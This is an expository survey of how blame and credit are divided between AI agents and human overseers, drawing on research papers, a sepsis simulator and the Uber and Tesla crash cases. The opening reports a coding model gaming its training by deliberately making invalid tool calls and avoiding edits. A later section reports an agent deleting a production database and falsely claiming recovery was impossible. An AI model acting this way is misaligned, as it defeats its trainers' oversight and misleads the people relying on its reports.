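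Composer also found two loopholes. The engineers had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately when it was likely to fail at the task. If interrupted sessions were discarded, an agent could similarly learn to provoke an interruption when it was likely to fail. The second loophole arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, much as RLIF's lunar lander learned to stay off the ground. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

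In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a model on the code that remains after the user has corrected its suggestion. Their system waits until the user has finished with that part of the code, then trains the model to produce the final version from the original context. In the running example, this would teach the learner to reach the working build directly, and the careless edit would get no credit. When the system was tested on code completion at Tencent Cloud, users' acceptance of suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Completions are short, however, and after a long agent session the final code may reflect decisions that the agent could not have predicted at the start.

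The user's next message is another source of feedback. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads this message and scores the agent's previous reply +1, 0 or −1. If the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a hint. Training then moves the agent towards what it would have written with that hint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) likewise assigns credit to individual tokens, blaming those to which the model assigns a lower probability after reading the complaint.

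Both methods assign credit more precisely than a single reward for the session, but they attach a complaint to the reply just before it. If a user discovers at turn ten that an edit at turn two broke the build, they penalize the wrong reply. The OpenClaw-RL experiments on learning from users also relied on simulated users.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a simulated user based on real behaviour in SWE-chat. The agent trains only on its final reply in each synthetic session, with the earlier turns as context. Like HABC's rule of labelling only the steps after the last handback, this avoids rewarding a mistake that came before a repair, but it doesn't discourage the mistake either.

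### Counting the user's share

Ou and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 web tasks, with three of the paper's authors as the users. The agent marked each task as a success or a failure, and the user could overrule it. A task counted as "agent-driven" if the agent took the last step.

| Model | Success, agent alone | Success, person alone | Success together | Person's share of steps | Tasks completed by the agent's last step |
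|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 89% | 95% | 15.2% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 89% | 81% | 46.5% | 5% |

Neither of the last two columns is a good measure of who deserves credit for the success. The last-step rule would credit the agent with every rescued episode in which it made the final insertion, but give it nothing if the user clicked the final button after the agent had done all the other work. The share of steps counts finding the right forum and scrolling down a page equally.

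The Shapley value, used earlier to divide blame, divides the credit differently. Adding GPT-4o raises success by 48 points when there is no person and by 6 points when there is one, so GPT-4o gets the average, 27 points. The person gets the other 68 of the 95 points, or 72% of the credit, after taking 15% of the steps. Llama gets −2 points despite taking more than half the steps, although with so few tasks, a result this close to zero could be due to chance.

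This calculation ignores effort, which is where GPT-4o helped most. People needed 9.9 steps per task on their own and 1.1 with the agent. They also had to watch the agent, which could add half a minute per task at up to five seconds for each of its 6.4 steps.

### Interventions that make the agent fail

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., February 2026) showed that intervening can itself do harm. No person intervened in the experiments, which compared a critic model, a small language model that predicts whether the agent will fail, with simple rules such as intervening at random. Given one failing and one successful case, the critic rated the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time.

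On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several sources, the agent alone succeeded 57.0% of the time. The researchers tried six rules for when to undo the agent's last action and make it try again, and all six lowered the success rate. Under these rules, the rate ranged from 41.7%, when the rule intervened at half of all steps, to 54.0%, with the critic model at its best setting.

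Write p for the agent's failure rate when left alone. Let r be the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

p r − (1 − p) d,

so intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a pilot on simulated household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the threshold at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test, the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

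Nearly all the harm on HotPotQA came from interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Undoing a correct answer often led it to search unnecessarily. A session-wide reward or RLIF's penalty would then count against the agent's original answer. Vasudev and colleagues could identify the real cause because they ran the same tasks with and without intervention, which is much easier in software than on a robot. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses hindsight in a similar way to train a model that redirects or pauses coding agents. Its training labels depend on whether the agent could have recovered alone.

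People may do less harm than the critic model because they can supply the right step instead of just rejecting the wrong one. In the CowPilot tests, human help nearly doubled GPT-4o's success rate. But people can also introduce errors. When Tan and colleagues inserted plausible but incorrect edits from a simulated user into coding tasks, success fell by an average of 7.7 points across nine models, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the agent had left the conflicting code in place. The simulated user introduced the error in these runs and the agent failed to correct it, so a label showing who wrote the faulty lines would only partly explain the failure.

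### Errors that outlast a takeover

An agent's mistake can also mislead the person who takes over. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from Replit that deleted a production database in July 2025 and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A person who believed that report might not have tried to restore the data.

Yan and colleagues built a mathematical model of when to delegate work to an agent and when to take it back. They distinguish false beliefs about the project from invalid actions, and let each kind of error make both kinds more likely for a while. In their simulations, the rate of errors of type i at time t is

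λ_i(t) = μ_i + (1 − e) Σ φ_ij(time since the error),

where the sum runs over all past errors and j is the type of each. The baseline rate is μ_i, φ_ij is an effect that fades with time, and e is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1. A takeover doesn't reset the sum. The person now directs the work, but the AI's suggestions still feed into it.

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 errors per hour and an earlier mistake by the agent still adds 0.2 when the person takes over. With a checking effort of 0.5, the rate is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 errors per hour. Half of the errors expected at that moment come from the agent's mistake, but a control-source label would assign all of them to the person.

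The lasting effect and its reduction by checking are both assumptions of the model. In 78 test sessions from coding-agent logs, containing 52 errors, a model that included past errors predicted the timing of later ones better than a model without them. Errors could also cluster because some tasks are harder than others, so this result doesn't prove that one error causes the next.

How long a person should stay in control depends heavily on the assumed strength of the effect of past errors. In simulations that began with the AI in charge, the learned policy put the person in control 46.4% of the time. Halving the effect cut this share to 0.9%, while increasing the effect by half raised it to 73.6%.

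## An AI and a clinician in a simulated sepsis ward

If a patient dies after an AI and a clinician have shared the treatment decisions, dividing the responsibility means working out what would have happened had one of them acted differently. The hospital can't test this directly because it can treat the patient only once, whereas a programmer can run the same task with and without an intervention and compare the results.

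In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulator tracks a patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and glucose. In each round, the AI proposes one of eight treatments, each a combination of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The clinician either accepts the proposal or overrides it with another treatment, so an override is a takeover that lasts one round. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

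The clinician is also a program, which learned its treatments from the simulator's true probabilities. The AI learned from a version that exaggerates the benefits of antibiotics and understates those of vasopressors. A parameter μ represents the clinician's trust in the AI, and the clinician overrides the AI less often when μ is higher. The chance of an override is the same in every state, whereas a real overseer would step in more often when the patient was getting worse.

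### Replaying an episode with the same luck

A structural causal model describes each event as a fixed function of its causes and a random term:

X = f(causes of X, U)

The causes of the patient's next state are the current state and the treatment, and the causes of the clinician's choice are the patient's state and the AI's proposal. U stands for all other influences, such as how this patient's body happens to respond. Once every U has a value, the model produces exactly one course of events.

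To replay an episode, researchers first infer which values of U fit the record. They then change one action and run the model forward with the same values, letting both parties respond to the new situation. Several sets of values may fit, so the sepsis experiments averaged over 100 samples. The result is the action's total counterfactual effect:

effect = expected outcome with the other action, given the record − recorded outcome

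Different models can fit the same data but imply different outcomes for an individual patient. Suppose that 60% of similar patients die on ventilation and 30% die on vasopressors, and that a ventilated patient has died. Let U be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one model, patients die on ventilation if U is below 0.6 and on vasopressors if U is below 0.3. This patient's U must have been below 0.6, and half of that range is above 0.3, so vasopressors would have saved the patient with probability 50%. A second model has the same rule for ventilation, but patients die on vasopressors if U is above 0.7. In that model, vasopressors would certainly have saved this patient. Both models predict the same death rates, so even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish them.

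Statisticians call such a quantity non-identifiable. Triantafyllou and colleagues make it identifiable by assuming noise monotonicity. They rank the possible outcomes and assume that, for any given treatment, raising U never leads to a lower-ranked outcome. In the example, if survival ranks above death, this assumption selects the first model, which gives an answer of 50%.

The sepsis simulator supplies probabilities but not the functions behind them, so the researchers had to choose the rankings. The main patterns persisted when they used five randomly chosen sets of rankings instead. But on a separate task where they knew the right answers, a wrong ranking sometimes caused large errors. The general patterns are therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any one patient.

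### Decisions that caused the outcome

The but-for test is the simplest way to connect a decision to a death. It counts a decision as a cause if the patient would have lived had the decision been different. The test can fail when another decision would have led to the same result. Suppose the AI proposes the wrong drug and the clinician accepts it, but the clinician would have switched to that same drug if the AI had proposed the right one. Changing the AI's proposal would not have saved the patient, so the proposal is not a but-for cause, even though the patient died from the drug the AI proposed.

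Under the modified version of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, we can hold other events as they actually were when testing whether something was a cause. If we hold the clinician's acceptance fixed, the right proposal would have saved the patient, so the AI's proposal counts as a cause.

Holding an action fixed can also give strange answers. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* discusses an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin poisons the coffee only because they saw the antidote go in, and the victim survives. If the poisoning is held fixed, the antidote caused the survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. The drug example has the same problem, because this clinician would never have accepted the right drug. The paper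 therefore proposes a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it chose.

The choice of definition can greatly affect how responsibility is assigned. In simulated rounds of the card game Goofspiel with 12 actions, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition mishandled at least two actions in most games, and the but-for test mishandled at least three. Correcting these errors changed the players' degrees of responsibility, with a maximum total change of between 50% and 112% depending on how the researchers calculated them.

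A common measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern assigns a decision a degree of responsibility of 1/k, where k is the smallest number of decisions, including that one, that would all have had to change to alter the outcome. If a different choice by the clinician would have been enough to save the patient, the choice the clinician made has a degree of 1. If the AI's proposal in round 4 and the clinician's acceptance in round 9 both had to change, each has a degree of 1/2. An AI could therefore lower its degree of responsibility by making three mistakes that all had to be undone instead of one. The 2022 paper's methods remove this advantage.

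Finding the causes is also a large search problem, because eight treatments over 20 rounds allow about 10¹⁸ sequences of proposals. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) use Monte Carlo tree search to focus on the more promising combinations, then calculate responsibility from the causes the search finds.

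### Shares that add up

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are awkward for dividing something like a compensation payment. The Shapley shares used earlier to divide blame and credit add up to the whole. Suppose no patients would survive untreated, the AI alone would save 10% of them, the clinician alone would save 90%, and the two together would save them all. The AI raises survival by 10 percentage points whether it is added first or second, so its share is 10% and the clinician's is 90%.

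These shares describe average performance and may not fit any individual patient. The AI might save one group of patients and the clinician an entirely different group, in which case no patient's survival would be 10% due to the AI. Each party's share also depends on what the other can do. If the clinician alone could save everyone, the AI's share would fall to 0.05 even if the AI did not change.

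The case for the Shapley value is that it is the only method that satisfies four fairness axioms. Efficiency requires the shares of credit to add up to the total. Symmetry requires equal shares for equal contributions, and invariance requires a zero share for anyone who contributes nothing. Contribution monotonicity requires that a party's share depend only on what that party adds to each possible group, and never fall when those additions grow.

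Under the Shapley value, an agent can improve the group's result and still receive more blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2021) use the name "performance monotonicity" for the axiom that forbids this, and they prove that no method of assigning blame can satisfy it together with efficiency, symmetry and invariance.

Their counterexample can be restated in clinical terms, with the numbers rescaled. The AI and the clinician can each do nothing, apply a half-measure or give the full treatment. If both do nothing, every patient dies. If at least one gives the full treatment, every patient survives, unless the other applies a half-measure, which interferes with the treatment and limits survival to 45%.

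At first, the AI and the clinician both do nothing, and survival is 100 points below the best possible result. Either could have prevented this alone, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 50 points of blame. The AI then switches to the half-measure, and survival rises to 45%. The clinician can no longer improve the result, so by invariance the clinician gets no blame, and by efficiency the AI gets all 55 points of the remaining shortfall. The switch therefore raises the AI's blame by five points, even though more patients survive.

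Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a compromise called average participation. For each possible group, it takes the improvement the group could have made and divides it equally among the members who can make a difference. It then averages over the groups. The table applies three methods to the earlier jammed-part example with a sleeping overseer, where the shortfall was 0.819.

| Method | Learner's blame | Overseer's blame | Blame equals the shortfall | Improving never adds blame |
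|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party's own possible improvement | 0.82 | 0.73 | No, can exceed it | Yes |
| Shapley value | 0.45 | 0.36 | Yes | No |
| Average participation | 0.41 | 0.38 | No, can fall short | In a weaker form |

The researchers also tested the methods in a grid world where one agent could override another for a small penalty. The overriding agent planned its interventions using a model of the other agent, and the researchers varied that model's accuracy. The other two methods in the table assigned the overriding agent the least blame when its model was accurate, but the Shapley value did not, so an overseer could get less blame by misjudging the agent. The Shapley value therefore suits a payment that must be divided in full, but it is a risky basis for rewarding or penalising overseers.

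### Effects that pass through the other party

Suppose a replay shows that a different proposal from the AI would have saved the patient. That proposal may have been a better treatment, or it may only have prompted the clinician to step in. An agent-specific effect measures the part of the proposal's effect on the outcome that passes through the later choices of one party, either the AI or the clinician.

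Triantafyllou and colleagues find the clinician-specific effect using three versions of the episode, all with the same random factors. In the first, the AI makes the alternative proposal, and they record the clinician's choices from then on. The second is the original episode. The third keeps the AI's proposal and later choices from the original episode but gives the clinician the choices recorded in the first version. The effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second.

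They searched 100 failed episodes at each level of trust for single alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8, and found 9,197. At μ = 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this set had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75, so most of the apparent benefit of a different proposal could come from the clinician's response to it. The 40% applies only to failed episodes that one changed action would probably have rescued, so it is weak evidence about treatment in general.

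The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. An older measure, the path-specific effect, could still be positive then. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that their measure could help show how much a clinician trusts an AI. But calculating it requires knowing the clinician's policy, including the override rate, and a hospital could count the overrides instead.

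Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect of an action. In one failed episode, the clinician accepted the AI's proposal of antibiotics and ventilation in round 10. Overriding it with antibiotics and vasopressors would have succeeded with probability 82%. To see how much of this came from later choices, the researchers kept the original treatment in round 10 but had both parties act afterwards as they would have after the override. That alone gave a success probability of about 0.374. The remaining 0.446 came from the override's effect on the patient's state:

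0.82 = 0.374 (later choices) + 0.446 (patient's state)

The two parts add up to the total because the second, the patient's part, is measured with the later choices already changed. If it were measured with the recorded choices instead, it would generally be different, and the sum might not equal the total.

The clinician-specific and AI-specific effects don't generally add up to their joint effect either. Across 8,728 alternative actions, their sum differed from it by as much as 95%. Applying the Shapley value to these effects gives shares that add up to the total. In the example, 54.4% of the total is attributed to the patient's state, about 26.5% to the AI's later choices and 19.1% to the clinician's.

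Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician might bear 73.5% of the blame for accepting the proposal, a figure that excludes the AI's part. They reason that a clinician should foresee how a treatment affects the patient and what they would do next, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI would respond. The remaining 26.5% isn't necessarily the AI's fault, since its later proposals may have been reasonable given the patient's condition at the time. The argument for excluding that share would be weaker if the clinician had worked with the same AI for years.

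### How much the automation leaves open

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure human responsibility without replaying an episode. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about the result that remains once the automation's output is known. For a single decision, this is

human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the final decision, Y is the automation's output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits.

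Suppose an AI recommends vasopressors for half of all patients, and the clinician reverses one recommendation in ten at random. Knowing the recommendation reduces the uncertainty about the treatment from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the clinician's responsibility is 47%. The clinician's responsibility drops to 8% if they reverse one recommendation in 100, and to zero if they accept every recommendation.

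Calculating this measure requires only a record of recommendations and final decisions, which a hospital is much more likely to have than a causal model. But the measure doesn't account for whether the reversals help the patient. It would also be zero for a clinician who reversed every recommendation, because the AI's output would again predict the treatment perfectly. It describes a clinician's average influence over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular death.

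Douer and Meyer report that, in a first empirical test, the model could predict how much responsibility people actually took on. The model does not yet cover the effects of time, such as a clinician relying more on the AI when a decision is urgent. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the model, leaves more complex automation and other types of interaction to later work.

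### A small share can hide a serious fault

To replay a real patient's treatment, a hospital would need to know how the patient responds to each treatment and how the clinician and the AI choose among them. The replay methods also assume that the random terms are independent, which rules out hidden confounding, such as a clinician acting on a symptom that nobody recorded. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that such assumptions often fail in practice. They suggest giving a range instead of a single figure, although the parts might then no longer add up to the total. In the ventilation example, the range would be 50% to 100%.

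Errors in estimating how people behave can also lead to unfair blame. When Triantafyllou and colleagues calculated Shapley shares from estimated policies, an agent's share of the blame was typically too large, and the excess grew as the estimates became less certain. A cautious version of the method avoided this but assigned less blame in total, which weakens the incentive to behave well.

Even an exact causal share doesn't show whether someone broke a rule. In an example from the same paper, one driver runs a stop sign and could have done nothing else to prevent the resulting crash. The other driver obeys the law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based only on outcomes assigns more blame to the second driver. In the sepsis ward, a clinician who approves every proposal without reading it has a clinician-specific effect and a ResQu score of zero, even though the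 clinician's job was to review them.

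## Two fatal crashes and how people divide the blame

In one fatal crash, an Uber employee was supervising a self-driving test car. In another, a Tesla owner was pressing the accelerator of a car with driver assistance. Prosecutors and jurors had to decide whether the person in the driver's seat had neglected a duty, and how far each company shared the blame. The evidence came from logs, cameras, simulations and the drivers' own accounts.

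### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as the overseer, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the table summarizes the car's data from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

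| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Travelling along the next lane or stationary |
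| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turned the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early enough but did not recognize that she was crossing. Each time it reclassified her, it ignored her earlier positions and either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move as objects of the new class usually do, such as by riding along a lane. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

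At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system then held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system gave Vasquez no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, and by then it was too late to prevent it.

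Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. The system needed about a second to reach the hardest braking it was permitted, so the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 mph or more. Even braking as hard as the road's grip allowed, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop, which leaves almost no margin. Most of the chance to avoid the crash had passed in the four seconds before the delay.

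The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with that braking active and no response from the driver. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research with a dummy and a bicycle also ended with no collision or a much slower one.

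Vasquez switched off the automated system when she turned the wheel, about 35 centimetres before impact. A control-source label would record her as the driver at the moment of collision, although the system had been driving for the previous 19 minutes. RLIF would do no better, because it would first penalise the late slowdown, not the earlier errors that mattered.

### The operator and her employer

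A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

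Earlier in the same trip, the system had warned Vasquez that it was disengaging. She took over three seconds later and handed control back ten seconds after that. She could therefore manage a handoff when warned. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, far too late even for someone with a foot over the brake.

Uber had made inattention more likely and harder to catch. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB cited research showing that the more reliable a machine is, the less closely people watch it, a tendency known as automation complacency.

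An attentive operator, Volvo's automatic braking, or software that kept track of Herzberg's earlier positions would therefore each probably have saved her. All three pass the but-for test, so it can't show which matters most. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB investigates to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame, so this ranking is not a legal finding. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

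The criminal case shifted attention further from Uber to Vasquez. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) reviewed the evidence because prosecutors in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the office found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but recommended further investigation of Vasquez, according to Fortune (2019). By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

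Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The prosecutor argued that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber shared the blame because it had left her without a second employee. Her lawyers also disputed where she had been looking, saying the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone.

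Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, live monitoring of the operator's gaze and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also phased out the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it. These changes are good evidence that Uber could have reduced the earlier risks, but weaker evidence of what it should have known before the crash.

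### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which can hold a set speed and keep the car in its lane but requires the driver to watch the road.

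McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Autopilot could no longer slow the car for traffic in the usual way, although its steering assistance can keep working during such an override. A single label for the source of control can't describe this situation, just as it couldn't describe the blended commands in *BlenDAgger*.

Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding in the dark, ran a stop sign and admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla added that it had given extensive warnings, which McGee neither read nor followed, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision.

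The plaintiffs, Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon, blamed the design, which let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not suited to, checked their attention through the steering wheel instead of with a camera, and limited automatic braking to obstacles in the car's own lane. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, they also argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and so encouraged drivers to stop paying attention.

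These theories rely on different counterfactuals. Automatic braking would have had to override a driver who was pressing the accelerator, and the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that braking for objects outside the lane can cause dangerous false alarms. Blocking Autopilot on that road would have helped only if McGee had then driven more carefully, since people also drop phones in ordinary cars. A camera seems the most direct remedy for a driver looking at the floor, but it would have had to change his behaviour within seconds or have trained him out of the habit earlier. Tesla's lawyers called the experts' evidence on these questions speculative.

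Tesla had used the same defence before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury did not blame the company. The victims in *Benavides* were not in the Tesla and had not agreed to any of its warnings. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot's design defective.

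### From a third of the fault to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Like Shapley shares, the percentages had to add up to the whole, but the jurors had no formula for calculating them.

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla owed only its own share of this:

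0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

McGee's share came to about $86 million. He had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant at the trial. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla therefore faced about three quarters of the $329 million total, although it was assigned a third of the fault. It had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

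Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. One dispute concerns a Florida law that caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.6 times the full $129 million, so the cap would reduce the award only if the court measures it against Tesla's share. Tesla also argued that the US Constitution caps the award at that share. The table shows what each argument would be worth in millions of dollars, with each figure rounded separately.

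| Outcome | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury's verdict | 43 | 200 | 243 |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | 43 | 128 | 170 |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's share | 43 | 43 | 85 |
| No punitive damages | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| No punitive damages, and total losses cut to $69 million | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Even if Tesla loses on fault, the amount it owes could vary about tenfold. That range depends mostly on whether Tesla must pay punitive damages, and little on the percentages of fault. Florida law allows punitive damages only for conduct close to a reckless disregard for human life. Tesla cited a Florida appeals court decision from earlier in 2025 that rejected them in another Autopilot case, on a record Tesla called materially identical.

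Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's request in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held McGee primarily responsible. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cap the punitive award at three times Tesla's share. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that August, so the trial court's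 $243 million figure could still change on appeal.

### Whom the public blames

Experiments on blame give some idea of whether the jury's split was unusual. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some cases, the second driver wrongly overrode a safe course. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both made a mistake.

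When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Both real crashes resemble the second case, at least if Autopilot was defective, as the jury found. The jury assigned 67% of the blame to McGee, which fits the pattern.

Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient on faulty automation, and that national safety rules might regulate it better. The punitive award in *Benavides* is evidence against such leniency, but one verdict can't refute an experiment, particularly since the jurors heard a full trial and the participants read short descriptions. The award does show that jurors can hold a driver mostly responsible for a crash and still impose a large penalty on the company for how it designed or sold the car.

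In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues tested whether people make allowances for automation's effect on a driver's attention. Participants judged the driver, the vehicle and its manufacturer after a crash. They mostly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash. Not knowing about automation complacency therefore can't fully explain why people blame drivers. Some may think that a driver who turns on such a system accepts the risk of losing concentration.

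Other studies show that people are not generally lenient towards machines. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people made some allowance for difficult situations when judging both automated cars and human drivers, but blamed the automated cars more. Liu and Du (2022) found that when a human and an automated system share the driving, people judge a crash more harshly if the automation caused it than if the human did. This qualifies the finding by Awad and colleagues that when only one driver is at fault, that driver gets more blame, whether human or machine.

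De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect even when the automated car was not at fault. Participants were more likely to imagine how the car could have avoided the accident, and so held its maker more liable than a human driver in the same position. When a car has an inattentive overseer, people may find it easiest to imagine the overseer looking up. That would reconcile these results with those of Awad and colleagues, though the studies differ in too many ways to confirm this explanation.

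Public opinion is evidence of how juries may behave, but it doesn't show who deserves the blame. In the Beckers experiment, the participants' beliefs about the driver's abilities are a reason to doubt how they assigned blame.

### A gap in responsibility, or a person to fill it

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either responsible for the results. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that no one can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

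Neither crash is a clear example of a responsibility gap. Nobody at Uber could have predicted the order in which the system would switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", but people had chosen to ignore an object's history after each switch, not to account for jaywalkers and to delay emergency braking. Tesla's engineers likewise chose how Autopilot checked a driver's attention. A real gap would require harmful behaviour that came from training and that no reasonable test or safeguard would have caught. Such a gap is harder to find when an overseer is paid to catch unexpected failures, because somebody could nearly always have done something.

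Madeleine Clare Elish warns of this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), where she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The metal protects the people inside, whereas the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly manually with unreliable readings. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them in that position.

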